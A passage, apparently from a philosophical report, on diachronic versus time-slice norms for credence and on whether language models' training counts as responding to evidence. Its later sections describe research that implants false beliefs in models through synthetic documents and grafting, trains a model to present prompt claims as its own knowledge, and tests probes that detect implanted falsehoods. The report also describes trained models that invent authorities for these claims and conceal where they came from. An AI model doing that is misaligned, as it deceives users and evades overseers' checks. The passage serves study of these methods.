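If the coin is fair, your colleague divides her credence equally between heads and tails and scores 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. If it is biased, she has credence 0.75 in heads and scores 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.125. By your present credences, the expected score of taking hers is therefore

0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.125 = 0.275

Lower scores are better, so you should expect to gain from the exchange, although you will lose the information that the coin landed heads. If it had landed tails, you should refuse. Tails is fairly good evidence that the coin is fair, so your expected score would be about 0.44, compared with 0.71 for hers.

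This doesn't contradict Greaves and Wallace's result. Their plans specify which credences to adopt on each piece of evidence, and no particular set of credences looks better to you than your own. After learning "heads", you would expect a score of 1.1 from the credences your colleague has if the coin is fair, and 0.725 from those she has if it is biased. The exchange looks good because you will get the first set if the coin is fair and the second if it is biased. A plan that depends only on your own evidence can't match your credences to the truth in this way.

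The case leaves conditionalization intact as a rule for learning something without losing anything else. But it shows that we can't defend lifelong conditionalization just by saying that rational people maximize expected accuracy, because maximizing it here means giving up something you know. To keep lifelong conditionalization, a defender of diachronic norms would have to deny that the exchange is epistemically rational, even if it is useful. Carr's more permissive alternative, on which an ideally rational agent's credences change only to maximize their expected accuracy, would allow the exchange.

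This norm still forbids pointless changes of mind, but it no longer always prevents you from discarding what you have learned. Under this norm, whether you should keep your credences or take your colleague's also depends on which questions you care about. If you care only about how the coin landed, keeping your credences gives a perfect score of 0, whereas taking your colleague's has an expected score of 0.1375.

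## Can norms on single moments produce stable belief?

Most people's opinions are fairly steady, and we think less of someone like Fickle Frank, whose opinions keep changing. Conditionalization explains why, since it forbids changes of mind without new evidence. But conditionalization relates beliefs at different times, so if every norm concerns a single moment, we need another explanation. Hedden argues that if people's evidence is fairly steady, their beliefs will be fairly steady as a by-product of believing what they ought to at each moment.

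### One prior, used afresh each time

Hedden's substitute for conditionalization ignores a person's earlier credences. Let P be a starting prior and let E be all the evidence the person has now. Then her credence in any hypothesis H should now be

P(H | E)

Suppose the museum visitor has evidence E1 at breakfast and learns E2, that the lights are on, when she reaches the gate. The rule gives her the credence P1(H) = P(H | E1) at breakfast. At the gate it gives her

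P2(H) = P(H and E1 and E2) / P(E1 and E2)

If we divide the top and bottom by P(E1), we get

P2(H) = P1(H and E2) / P1(E2) = P1(H | E2)

which is what conditionalization requires. In the original example, this is 0.48 / 0.60 = 0.80. The derivation needs E1 to be part of her evidence still when she reaches the gate, and it needs P to be the same function both times.

The two rules give different credences when she loses evidence. If by evening she has forgotten whether the lights were on, and nothing else relevant has changed, her evidence is E1 again. Hedden's rule then returns her credence to 0.50, while conditionalization keeps it at 0.80.

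New information can also remove old evidence. Suppose you see a jelly bean, become certain that it is red, and then learn that you are colour-blind. Jonathan Weisberg points out that conditionalizing on this news leaves you just as sure that the bean is red, because before you looked you thought your eyesight had no bearing on its colour. Hedden says that "the bean is red" is no longer part of your evidence, so your credence falls. That result is sensible, but Hedden's rule doesn't explain why you lose the evidence, which he leaves to a theory of evidence.

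Dorr (2008), in *Some Rational Constraints on Self-Locating Belief*, treats the prior as part of a person's ideal dispositions for forming beliefs. She is disposed, at any time, to have the credences that this one prior supports given her evidence at that time. Dorr also states the coherence over time that he associates with such dispositions. If Et is her evidence at an earlier time and Eu her evidence at a later one, then

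later credence in H given Et = earlier credence in H given Eu

This covers forgetting as well as learning. The visitor who has forgotten about the lights should still have a conditional credence of 0.80 that the museum was open, given that the lights were on.

### 0.3 at noon and 0.7 at one

Now suppose that several starting priors are reasonable. On the visitor's evidence, one gives credence 0.3 that the museum is open and another gives 0.7. Her credence is 0.3 at noon, 0.7 at one o'clock and 0.3 again at two, though her evidence stays the same. At each moment some reasonable prior supports her credence, so she never breaks a rule that requires only such support.

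Hedden blocks this with Uniqueness, the principle that a body of total evidence makes only one state of opinion rational, and the same one for everybody. At least one of her two credences is then irrational, and she breaks a synchronic norm whenever she has it. The same is true of Frank. Permissivists, who hold that the same evidence can make several states of opinion rational, need a further rule if they want to criticize the visitor. It must require her to keep the prior she started from, and conditionalization serves as that rule.

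Uniqueness implies that she has the wrong credence at some point in the day, but not that the switching itself is a mistake, which may be the fault we noticed. If 0.7 is the right credence, someone who stays at 0.3 all afternoon does worse than this woman, who is right part of the time.

Hedden gives two main reasons for accepting Uniqueness. First, a permissivist with credence 0.7 has to admit that she could just as rationally have had 0.3, and that only an accident of her history explains the difference, which makes her opinion look arbitrary by her own standards. Second, he argues that evidence can't support a proposition to two different degrees at once. Gideon Rosen defends permissivism by arguing that reasonable jurors and palaeontologists plainly disagree about the same evidence. Hedden answers that ideal rationality is a higher standard than everyday reasonableness, and that jurors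 bring different memories and background knowledge to the trial, so their total evidence differs. He adds that they should plausibly converge once they learn that they disagree.

The harder problem for Uniqueness is that nobody has been able to say what the one rational prior is. Rudolf Carnap tried to derive it from formal rules and failed, and attempts to spread probability equally over the possibilities have run into contradictions. Hedden replies that most permissivists also need standards that nobody can reduce to formal rules. Without such standards, permissivists couldn't fault someone who obeys the laws of probability but always expects the future to be unlike the past. This is a fair point, but ruling out the absurd priors may still leave many others. Simplicity and explanatory power can favour different hypotheses, for instance, and there may be no single correct way to weigh them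 against each other.

Hedden's best reply accepts this but says that a person shouldn't pick one of several equally good weightings. Her state of opinion should include all of them, so that she has a range of credences instead of a precise one. If the reasonable priors give the visitor everything from 0.3 to 0.7, then that whole range is her rational state. A precise credence of 0.3 or 0.7 goes beyond her evidence, so she is at fault all afternoon. (Adam Elga's argument against such ranges uses bets made at different times, which Hedden has already rejected as a test of rationality.) But this reply requires a single correct *set* of priors, and people who disagree about how to weigh simplicity may also disagree about which weightings are reasonable.

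Someone who rejects Uniqueness can still hold the time-slice view. They could, for instance, fault only a disposition to abandon one's credences. The visitor who switches every hour presumably has that disposition, but someone who switches only once may not, and Hedden concedes that this version of the view might allow some dramatic changes. A bolder option is to say that the switching is fine. Moss, in a passage Doody quotes, observes that we often forgive people who change their minds without new evidence. She says we object mainly when they do it quickly, repeatedly, unreflectively or for strategic reasons, and suggests that in those cases they may not have genuinely changed their minds.

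The visitor is a better example for a defender of diachronic norms than people who forget or discard evidence, because she keeps all her evidence. By the Brier score, she expects at noon that moving to 0.7 would lower her accuracy by 0.16, the square of the difference between her two credences. At one o'clock she expects the same loss from moving back, yet she makes both moves. If permissivism is true and she is irrational, then at least one norm links different times. The time-slice theorist therefore has to deny either permissivism or that she is irrational, and Hedden denies permissivism.

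### Why changing one's mind looks bad

Anyone who denies that the visitor is irrational should explain why she seems irrational. Doody offers such an explanation for choices, without taking a position on whether diachronic norms exist. He compares two game shows. In the first, you know that box A contains a skiing holiday and box B a beach holiday. You put a $50 voucher in one of the boxes, then choose which box to take home. You slightly prefer the beach, so you put the voucher in B. Then you change your mind, take A, and go skiing without the $50 you could have had.

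In the second show, the host has rolled a die. Box A holds a cruise and box B a ranch holiday, unless the die landed on six, in which case they are swapped. You prefer the ranch, so you put the voucher in B. You then learn that the die landed on six, so you take A. Again you get the holiday you want without the voucher, but this time your behaviour seems sensible.

Doody thinks the difference is that only the first contestant could have hidden what went wrong. If she had taken box B, she would have looked like someone who had wanted the beach all along. The second contestant has visibly lost a bet whatever she does. According to Doody, people have a standing desire to be able to tell a flattering but plausible story about themselves. We depend on cooperation, and nobody wants a partner who is unpredictable or who keeps losing bets, so social evolution has probably made us care about having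 such a story even when nobody is watching. If the first contestant has this desire when she makes her second choice, and nothing outweighs it, taking A breaks a synchronic norm because it is a poor way to get what she wants at that moment.

The explanation also fits our leniency in other cases. Jean-Paul Sartre described a student torn between fighting the Nazis and caring for his mother. Suppose he joins the army, finishes basic training and then goes home to her. We don't call him irrational, although it would have been better never to leave. Doody points out that the stakes are high enough to outweigh his self-image, that months have passed, and that the decision may change what kind of person he is.

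A solitary alien with no interest in its reputation is more of a problem, because it would seem just as irrational as the first contestant. Doody replies that we learned to judge rationality by dealing with social creatures, so we shouldn't trust our judgement about the alien very far.

The explanation applies less clearly to credences than to choices. Frank's colleagues would find him hard to rely on, which gives him a reason to appear consistent, but he could appear consistent by keeping his doubts to himself. Doody's account may explain why we disapprove of Frank, but it doesn't give him an *epistemic* reason to keep his credences steady. Our disapproval might equally have developed because fickle thinkers really are making a mistake.

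### Remembered credences and conflicting evidence

There is a way to get steadiness from the present without Uniqueness. Cassell's *Time-Slice Epistemology for Bayesians* compares Hedden's rule with one that Christopher Meacham proposed in 2010, which replaces a person's earlier credences with her present beliefs about them. Let p1, p2 and so on be the credence functions she thinks she may have had before learning E. Her new credence in H should be

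(credence that she had p1) × p1(H | E) + (credence that she had p2) × p2(H | E) + …

Suppose the visitor sees the lights but isn't sure what she thought at breakfast. She has credence 0.75 that her credence at breakfast in "open" given "lights on" was 0.80, and credence 0.25 that it was 0.40. Her credence that the museum is open should now be 0.75 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.70.

The rule also deals with the visitor who switches every hour. If she remembers at one o'clock that her credence at noon was 0.3, and she has learned nothing relevant since, she must stay at 0.3. Hedden can't accept this solution, however, because it violates Impartiality. It also preserves bad opinions. Someone who remembers taking a credence of 0.99 from a horoscope would have to keep it. (Meacham doesn't endorse the time-slice view himself. He offers the rule to Bayesians who have internalist sympathies.)

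Cassell has two objections to Meacham's rule. The first is that it gives no advice to the many people who have no opinion about their earlier credences. The second, which she considers more serious, is that the rule isn't continuous with conditionalization. Jeffrey's rule for uncertain evidence becomes conditionalization when the evidence is certain, but Meacham's rule doesn't become conditionalization when you are certain of your earlier credences, because you can be certain and wrong. If the visitor is sure that her conditional credence at breakfast was 0.80 when it was really 0.30, Meacham's rule gives her 0.80 and conditionalization gives her 0.30. A time-slice theorist may not mind, since anyone who thinks only the present matters should want the two rules to disagree when memory fails.

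Cassell argues that Hedden's rule fails when a person's evidence conflicts. Suppose the visitor remembers that a flag seemed to be flying an hour ago, but now there seems to be no flag. If her present evidence includes both "flag" and "no flag", then P(H | E) is undefined, because every prior assigns probability zero to a contradiction.

An obvious answer is that her evidence is only that there *seemed* to be a flag earlier and that there seems to be none now, which is consistent. Another is that only truths can be evidence. Cassell objects that either answer ties the rule to a particular theory of evidence, whereas Hedden sees it as an advantage that his rule works with almost any. She is right that the rule would become less neutral, but the loss seems small, since any theory on which a person can have contradictory evidence will cause trouble for most updating rules.

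Her own substitute keeps Hedden's single rational prior and adds the person's present view of her own reliability. When two pieces of evidence conflict, each gets a weight equal to her confidence that it came from the more reliable process. Suppose the visitor has credence 0.75 that her first look at the flagpole was the more reliable one, and that the rational prior gives "open" a probability of 0.75 if there is a flag and 0.4 if there isn't. Her credence that the museum is open should then be

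0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.4 ≈ 0.66

If she has no view about which look was better, both looks get equal weight. If nothing conflicts, the evidence gets a weight of 1 and the rule is the same as Hedden's.

These weights can give strange results. If the visitor is certain that her first look was only very slightly better than her second, the rule makes her certain that there is a flag. Cassell acknowledges that her formula ignores *how much* more reliable one process is than another, and says she means it mainly as an illustration. The general idea could be kept with better weights, but it would still depend on a uniquely rational prior.

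### Deferring to experts

Hedden also needs a substitute for Reflection, the principle of deferring to your expected later credences, which fails when you expect to be irrational, like the drinker, or to have lost evidence. He proposes deferring to experts, whoever they are and whenever they live. An expert, in his sense, is anyone you take to have all your evidence and more, and to assess it rationally. For every H and n,

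your credence in H, given that A is an expert with credence n in H, should be n

Your future self is often an expert in this sense, which is why Reflection looked right, but your past self or a weather forecaster can also be one.

If two experts disagree about rain, with Alice's credence at 0.5 and Bob's at 0.75, you can't match both. But Hedden argues that you could never rationally be certain of such a disagreement. Experts know everything you know, so if you know both credences, then Alice and Bob each know them too, each knows that the other knows, and so on. In 1976 Robert Aumann proved that people in this position must have the same credence if they started from the same prior, and given Uniqueness, all rational people do.

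The remaining cases are those in which you don't know what the experts think but expect their credences to differ from yours on average. For these, Hedden adapts a proof that Weisberg and R. A. Briggs gave for a version of Reflection. Suppose the museum's caretaker has learned exactly one of several mutually exclusive things, and you share his prior. You know that only two of them would give him credence 0.8 that the museum will open. If you learn that his credence is 0.8, you know that one of those two is true. Your prior also gives the opening a probability of 0.8 on each of them, and since they can't both be true, it gives the same probability on "one or the other". So if you obey the laws of probability, your credence will match his.

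The proof assumes that you know the expert's prior, that you share it, and that the bodies of evidence he might have exclude each other and cover every case. Hedden admits that these assumptions are very strong. He gives an example from Timothy Williamson in which the last assumption fails. We can restate it using a ball that is equally likely to be red, blue or green.

| Colour of the ball | What you will learn | Later credence that it isn't green |
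|---|---|---|
| Red | It is red or green | 1/2 |
| Blue | It is blue or green | 1/2 |
| Green | It is green | 0 |

If you knew that your later credence would be 1/2, you could be certain that the ball isn't green, but deference tells you to have credence 1/2. You also violate the expected-future condition, despite conditionalizing correctly each time, because your credence now that the ball isn't green is 2/3 and your later credences average only 1/3. This can happen only if you won't be able to tell exactly what you have learned. If you could tell that you had learned only "red or green", you would know that the ball was red. Reflection fails here too, even with its exceptions, so Hedden concludes that any truth in Reflection belongs to the more general principle.

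Expert deference relies on Uniqueness as much as his rule for credences does. Suppose permissivism is true, and the visitor knows at noon that she will have credence 0.7 at one o'clock and 0.3 at two, having learned another trivial fact each time. Both later selves will be rational and have more evidence than she has now, so both count as experts, and deferring to them would require her to have credence 0.7 and credence 0.3 at the same time.

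### Losing track of the time

Some evidence goes out of date without anyone forgetting it. For example, you know in the morning that it is morning, but this is no longer true by evening. Philosophers call beliefs about one's own place in the world, such as "it is Monday", self-locating. Because self-locating evidence doesn't simply accumulate, the derivation linking Hedden's rule to conditionalization doesn't cover it. Builes's *Time-Slice Rationality and Self-Locating Belief* uses the Sleeping Beauty problem to work out what the time-slice view implies for self-locating beliefs.

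Beauty goes to sleep on Sunday, and experimenters toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, erase her memory of that day and wake her again on Tuesday. The wakings feel exactly alike. On Monday evening the experimenters tell her what day it is. Philosophers have given three main answers about her credence in heads.

| Position | Monday morning | Monday evening |
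|---|---|---|
| Thirder | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Lewisian halfer (after David Lewis) | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Double halfer | 1/2 | 1/2 |

At first, both sides assumed that Beauty's credence in heads must rise when she learns that it is Monday, because this rules out one of the two tails wakings. That assumption ruled out the double halfer's position, on which her credence stays at one half. Builes points out that the assumption is diachronic, so a time-slice theorist can reject it unless someone derives it from synchronic norms. Deriving it is hard because Beauty's evidence in the morning includes the fact that nobody has told her the day, and she no longer has that evidence by evening.

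His positive argument uses the Brier score. Let h be her credence in heads on waking. If she wants to minimize her expected *total* inaccuracy over all her wakings, she should minimize

1/2 × (1 − h)² + 1/2 × 2h²

which gives h = 1/3. If she averages over the wakings instead, the 2 disappears and the best value is 1/2. To choose between these aims, Builes imagines that on tails the Tuesday waking belongs to a duplicate of Beauty. She now has only one waking of her own either way, so minimizing her own total gives 1/2. The change from 1/3 to 1/2 depends only on who is identical to whom, which the time-slice view treats as irrelevant. Averaging gives 1/2 in both cases.

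Beauty could instead adopt another impersonal aim and add up the scores of everyone who might be in her position, duplicates included, which would favour 1/3 both times. Builes argues separately against this kind of thirder, using an example from Hannes Leitgeb in which there is an even chance that the history of the universe repeats forever. If more copies of your present situation make a hypothesis more probable, you should be certain of eternal repetition without any astronomical evidence.

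Thirders can avoid that result by counting only wakings of the same person, but then Beauty's credence in heads depends on questions about personal identity. Suppose surgeons replace half of her body before the Tuesday waking, and she has credence 1/2 that the person who wakes will be her. Her credence in heads would be 5/12, halfway between 1/3 and 1/2. If she spent Monday morning reading metaphysics and her credence in survival fell to 1/4, her credence in heads would rise to 11/24, but nobody should be able to learn about a coin toss by reading metaphysics. (Builes gives 3/8, which is the figure for a credence in survival of 3/4.)

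The general rule behind double halfing is to condition your prior only on the part of your evidence that isn't self-locating. Learning what day it is then never changes your opinions about anything else, so those opinions are very stable. But Titelbaum found an awkward consequence. Suppose the experimenters toss the first coin on Monday, after Beauty has woken, and toss a second fair coin on Tuesday that affects nothing. When she wakes, a double halfer who thinks the two tails wakings equally likely should have credence 1/2 that it is Monday and the coin will land heads, and 1/4 that it is Tuesday. Her credence that *today's* coin will land heads is therefore 1/2 + 1/4 × 1/2 = 5/8, although she knows that the coin is fair and that nobody has tossed it yet. Builes grants that this is a strong objection to anyone who became a double halfer to match credences to known chances. He thinks it should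 trouble a time-slice theorist less, since her reason was to keep personal identity out of epistemology, but whatever her reason, 5/8 is a strange credence to have that a fair coin will land heads.

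## Is training a response to evidence or an outside change?

The rules discussed so far all assume an agent that has evidence and can respond to it. Language models may not fit that description. Hofweber and colleagues argue that some of them have beliefs, and that synchronic norms apply to those beliefs but diachronic norms, such as conditionalization, do not yet. Their argument depends on what could count as a model's evidence, and on whether a model does anything itself when training changes its beliefs.

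### When a model has beliefs

Something can carry information without having beliefs. Tracks in the snow carry information about which animals went by, but the snow has no beliefs about them. According to Hofweber and colleagues, a state is a belief only if truth is part of its standard of correctness. If you imagine that you are the head chef at a French restaurant, your imagining isn't incorrect just because it is false, but a belief with the same content would be.

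Hofweber and colleagues think that a model straight out of pre-training has no states of this kind. Its internal states serve to predict how text continues, and they are good or bad only insofar as they help with that. The model may even contain a picture of the world, but a simpler, false picture would do the job perfectly well if it predicted the text better. Fine-tuning can change this. When people reward truthful answers, being true becomes part of what the states behind those answers are for. Connecting a model to a camera, or training it on text that developers chose because it was true, might have the same effect. Hofweber and colleagues concede that human raters reward what they *take* to be true, and that this may be too loose a connection to truth.

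To measure a model's credence in a proposition, they ask the model whether it is the case. They add up the probabilities that the model gives to every way of assenting, such as "yes" or "indeed", and do the same for dissent. Then

credence = assent / (assent + dissent)

Suppose we ask a model whether the museum is open, and it gives probability 0.6 to assenting and 0.2 to dissenting. The other 0.2 goes to replies that do neither, such as refusing to answer. Its credence that the museum is open is then 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. This measure leaves out replies like "I'm quite sure it is", because we may want to check separately whether a model's statements about its own confidence match its credences. It also won't work for a model that lies.

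The measure doesn't guarantee that the results are coherent. If we ask the same model whether the museum is *not* open, its credence might be 0.45, which adds up to 1.2 with its credence of 0.75 that the museum is open. By the Brier score, where lower is better, credences of 0.65 and 0.35 would be more accurate whatever the facts: they score 0.245 against 0.265 if the museum is open, and 0.845 against 0.865 if it is closed. James Joyce proved in 1998 that for any credences that violate the laws of probability, there are others that are more accurate whatever the facts. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that these laws apply to a model tuned for truthfulness just as they apply to us. They don't apply to a model that has only learned to predict text, since its aim is to match text that contradicts itself.

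Conditionalization requires more than this, because it is a rule for responding to evidence. People get evidence from perception or from what others tell them. Hofweber and colleagues say that language models have no perception, and that training a model on pictures, such as those in comic books, would not give it any. Developers can change a model's beliefs by fine-tuning or editing, but Hofweber and colleagues think these changes happen *to* the model, which doesn't make them in response to reasons. Whatever state the model ends up in, it ought to be coherent.

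The time-slice view leads to the same conclusion about such a model, but for a different reason. Hedden thinks that diachronic norms apply to nobody. Hofweber and colleagues regard conditionalization as a natural norm for human beings and think it might apply to future models, so their conclusion depends on their claims about how present models work.

### Evidence in the context

The claim that models lack evidence fits badly with what Hofweber and colleagues say about belief. They allow that a camera could make a model's states responsive to the truth, much as our eyes do for us, and that this could make those states beliefs. But they also say it isn't clear how a camera would provide evidence. If the camera connects the model to the world well enough for the model to have beliefs about what the camera shows, it's hard to see why the pictures wouldn't be evidence for those beliefs. They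 also count communication as a source of evidence for people, and a user who types "the museum's lights are on" seems to be communicating with the model.

The premise is even less convincing for agents, systems that act through tools and receive the results. *Belief-Calibrated Optimization* (2026) describes an agent that tries to improve a piece of software and keeps a written list of its beliefs about what will help. Before changing the code, it writes down which tasks it expects the change to affect and why. It then compares this prediction with the measured outcome and adds, revises, merges or removes beliefs accordingly, leaving unchanged those the outcome doesn't bear on. The agent changes its own list because of something it has found out, which is what Hofweber and colleagues find missing in fine-tuning. The embodied agents in *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026) similarly take in their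 previous belief state at each step, together with their last action and what they then observed.

Models don't always respond well to such evidence. According to *From Evidence to Belief* (2025), models are highly confident and accurate when the context contains true evidence, but they respond inconsistently to conflicting evidence and become less confident when given irrelevant evidence, which ought to make no difference. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) tests models by moving one compelling piece of evidence around an otherwise identical list of ten. For some models, that piece affected stated belief more when it came first.

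A model can fail in these ways and still be subject to the norms. Hofweber and colleagues distinguish a toaster, which no norm of rationality covers, from a person with contradictory beliefs, who violates one. A model that loses confidence after reading something irrelevant seems more like the person. Developers can also train models to do better. *BASIL* (2025) describes a method that has a model estimate the probabilities needed for a Bayesian update, selects the cases where its revised credence came closest to the correct one, and fine-tunes it on those. Training can evidently make a model more disposed to respond to evidence, whether or not training is itself a response to evidence.

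Even if context is evidence, it doesn't follow that diachronic norms apply. During a conversation, a model with fixed weights computes its answer at each step from the whole context. This roughly matches Hedden's rule, with the weights as the starting prior and the context as the present evidence, although the weights already reflect a great deal of text, whereas a starting prior comes before any evidence. A model that followed the rule perfectly would also satisfy conditionalization as long as the context only grew, without using its earlier credences. So the time-slice view of the norms could be right even if the critics of Hofweber and colleagues are right that context is evidence.

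Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, tested a model in which three of every four layers keep a running state instead of accessing the earlier text directly. This model is partly like the robot that stores no evidence and updates its old credences. But even in this model, an earlier state affects a later answer only through what the model still carries forward.

### Surgery and reading

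The other premise is that fine-tuning and editing are changes from outside. A change doesn't count as outside just because somebody else starts it, since pupils still learn from reading their teacher chose. But if a surgeon could implant a belief, the patient would not have learned it, because it wouldn't have come from any reasons the patient had. Methods of changing a model's weights range from something like surgery to something more like reading.

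Direct editing is one of the most targeted ways to change a model. A typical edit pairs the beginning of a sentence, such as "The Space Needle is in", with a new ending, such as "London". In *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) point out that the edit comes without the source, supporting evidence or surrounding conversation that a person would use to decide whether to believe it. They also see little reason to think that a few training steps would draw on an ability to revise beliefs. Pre-training uses a fixed body of text, and human raters supply a fixed set of labels, so neither stage requires the model to take in news about a changing world.

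Hase and colleagues built an artificial world out of facts from Wikidata, an online database, to see how far edits fall short. Some facts in this world make others likely. For example, where people studied affects what they probably do for a living. The researchers trained a small model from scratch on sentences about the world, and it memorized more than 90% of the world's 100,000 facts. They also fitted a Bayesian model to the same sentences to calculate exactly how each edit should change the other credences. They treated each edit as a definite amount of new evidence, for example 1,000 new sentences.

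In one case, Hase and colleagues changed where a woman had studied, which should have changed her most likely occupation from Hollywood producer to politician. The model learned the new university but didn't change its answer about her job. When an edit should have changed the answer to a related question like this, the model gave the edited fact correctly every time and the related fact 1% of the time. It didn't even become confident in a sentence saying that the edited claim "is true". Hase and colleagues used one editing method on a small model, and they note that a larger model might do better.

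A defender of conditionalization would call these bad updates, but anyone can see the fault without looking at the model's earlier credences, because its credences after the edit are inconsistent with each other.

Synthetic document fine-tuning is more like reading. Developers use a language model to write thousands of news articles, textbook passages and other documents that treat a claim as true, then train the target model on them much as in pre-training. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) compared this method with direct editing and with prompts written to be as convincing as possible. One test claim was that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. The researchers asked the model to write code for a smart oven, answer questions about safety in commercial kitchens, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. They also had another model argue with it over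 four turns. The table shows the general pattern.

| How developers introduced the claim | Does the model use it in related tasks? | Does it keep the claim when challenged? |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing prompt | Usually | Often not |
| Direct editing | Rarely | Rarely |
| Synthetic documents | Usually | Usually |

The exceptions are mostly claims that contradict basic knowledge, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. A model trained on documents about that law used it to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. The model resembles the woman who tells everyone the museum is closed on Mondays and then sets out to visit it on a Monday.

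Slocum and colleagues also trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell from a model's internal activity whether it was processing a true statement or a false one. After synthetic document training, ordinary probes usually classified the false claim as true. Stricter probes, trained specifically to catch implanted falsehoods, missed only the most plausible claims. Slocum and colleagues note that a probe may be detecting some oddity of the synthetic documents, so detection doesn't prove that the model disbelieves the claim.

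Implausible claims are harder to implant, which gives some support to the comparison with reading. We should expect this if a model's existing beliefs count against a new claim, as they do in conditionalization. However, when Slocum and colleagues told the model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from first principles, its belief in the claim fell only slightly. Letting a different model reason for longer before answering also made almost no difference. A person who learned that her evidence on some question had been faked would have a strong reason to doubt her answer. The tests measure how deeply a belief is held, and a belief can be deeply held because the believer ignores good reasons to give it up.

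Training can also change beliefs without providing any apparent evidence for them. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) describes an experiment with six sets of replies to the same situations. Each set expressed one belief about the speaker's worth, competence or connection to other people, but only as an immediate thought about what had just happened. Training on these thoughts also changed the more general beliefs behind them, although reacting as if one were worthless is hardly evidence of being worthless.

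Grafting, the method of *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026), is an even clearer case of outside change. Developers take a version of the model that has only been pre-trained and work out how its weights would have to change to fit a set of synthetic documents. Then they add the same changes to the finished, fine-tuned version. The finished model ends up with a belief based on documents it was never trained on. If training on documents is like reading them, grafting is like receiving a memory transplant from someone else who has.

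Hofweber and colleagues are therefore right about edits and grafts. Their premise is too simple for training on documents, where the result depends on what the documents contain and what the model already believes. But a model that keeps believing a claim after being told it was trained on something false is not responding to testimony as a careful person would.

### Told in the prompt or trained into the weights

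When a claim is in the context, the model can still identify its source. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, put false claims in a model's prompt and found that when it answered as if a claim were true, it nearly always attributed the claim to the prompt. They wanted a model that would treat whatever they wrote in a marked part of the prompt as its own knowledge, so they counted such replies as failures. To prevent them, they trained the model on documents about thousands of false claims, each document preceded by the claim it supported, and then tested it on claims that were not in the training data.

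On simple questions, the original model used the claim without mentioning its source in 9% of replies. That share rose to 65% after training on 100 claims and 86% after training on 10,000. If the user objected twice, citing authoritative sources, the trained model gave up the claims more often than models that had each been trained on documents about the claim being tested.

Someone testing how a model behaves when it believes something false can reasonably count naming the source as a failure. But naming the source is a better way to handle evidence. Someone who believes the museum is open because a sign said so can change her mind on hearing that the sign is out of date. After the training, the model asserted claims from the prompt as established knowledge, and in some replies it invented authorities for them and dismissed the truth as outdated. People also forget where they learned things,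 as Christensen did with the population of India, but he didn't make up a source.

The trained model may not believe the claims. In a further stage, Sutradhar and Roger rewarded the model for using a claim without mentioning the prompt, and they admit that this might only teach it to keep quiet about the prompt. So they counted how often words like "false" and "wrong" came up when they decoded the model's internal activity. False claims in the prompt produced many more of these words than true ones in the original model, but hardly more in the trained model. This is some evidence that the trained model wasn't just pretending, though it depends on how well a list of words can detect disbelief.

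### Can a training step be a rational update?

Even if a model doesn't control its own training, the training might change its credences in the way that rationality requires. Imagine a very simple system that stores one number, its estimate of some average. Training reduces the squared error by moving the estimate part of the way towards each new observation:

new estimate = old estimate + r × (observation − old estimate)

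The number r sets the size of the step. Suppose the system's estimate is the average of the n observations it has seen, and r is 1/(n + 1). The new estimate is then the average of all n + 1 observations. For example, if the estimate is 2 after 100 observations and the next observation is 5, the new estimate is 2 + 3/101, or about 2.03. A good statistician would make the same update. If r stays fixed instead, older observations count for less than newer ones, even if they are just as relevant. So the same procedure can be a rational update or a way of forgetting, depending on how an engineer sets r.

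Real networks are more complicated, but some researchers have tried to describe their training in similar terms. Aravanis (2025), in *Machine Learning as Iterated Belief Change à la Darwiche and Pearl*, studies networks whose inputs and outputs are all 0 or 1. A set of logical sentences can represent what such a network "believes", and training changes that set step by step. Aravanis shows that standard operations from the logic of belief revision can model these changes, including operations that obey principles about how successive revisions should fit together. Training can therefore have the *form* of rational revision, but this doesn't show that the network revises its beliefs for a reason. Similarly, Podgorski's well-placed lightning strikes could produce the same changes as conditionalizing without any reasoning taking place.

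Training differs from lightning, however, because each step depends on what the model predicted and how far the prediction was from the text, so the earlier state helps to cause the later one in a systematic way. Much human learning isn't deliberate either, since nobody decides how strongly an experience will affect their memory. We still count it as the person's own learning, presumably because the mechanism is part of the person. Podgorski's norms on reasoning apply to causal processes within a mind, so the question for a model is whether the training procedure is part of the agent. When a company trains a model for some months and then leaves its weights fixed, the natural answer is that it isn't.

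The answer is less obvious when a model produces its own training texts. Betz and Richardson (2023), in *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, trained small models on an artificial language that can express only which of two things comes first in an ordering. The models' credences were inconsistent even though the training texts were consistent. The credences gradually became more coherent when the researchers had the models generate texts expressing their own provisional beliefs and trained them further on these texts. After the researchers introduced new evidence, more of this training also changed related beliefs, roughly as conditionalization requires. Without the self-generated texts, the models did much worse at keeping their beliefs coherent.

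The researchers still ran the training, but the material for it came from each model's existing beliefs. This makes the training closer to thinking something through than to an edit. This is only one experiment in a very simple language, but it suggests that the distinction between rational updates and outside changes need not match the distinction between changes to context and changes to weights. If a future system decided when to train itself and on what, its training would be even harder to classify as an outside change.

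### A hundred old observations and fifty new ones

Continual learning, the training of one model on a series of tasks or datasets, raises the issue of this report in a particularly simple form. Suppose the one-number system has seen 100 observations with an average of 2, and its developers have since deleted them. Now it gets 50 new observations with an average of 5. If it had kept all the data, its estimate would be

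(100 × 2 + 50 × 5) / 150 = 3

If training simply makes the estimate fit the new observations as well as possible, it ends at 5. The developers can prevent this by adding a penalty for moving away from the old value. Training then looks for the estimate with the lowest total of

(sum of squared errors on the 50 new observations) + 100 × (estimate − 2)²

and that estimate is again 3. The penalty replaces the missing data exactly, because the squared errors on the old observations would have added up to 100 × (estimate − 2)² plus a constant. For this to work, the developers have to keep both the old average and the number of observations behind it.

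| What training uses | Final estimate |
|---|---|
| All 150 observations | 3 |
| The 50 new observations and a penalty of strength 100 | 3 |
| The 50 new observations and a penalty of strength 10 | 4.5 |
| The 50 new observations alone | 5 |

(A run without the penalty that started from 2 and stopped early would also end up somewhere between 2 and 5, with the old value acting through the starting point.)

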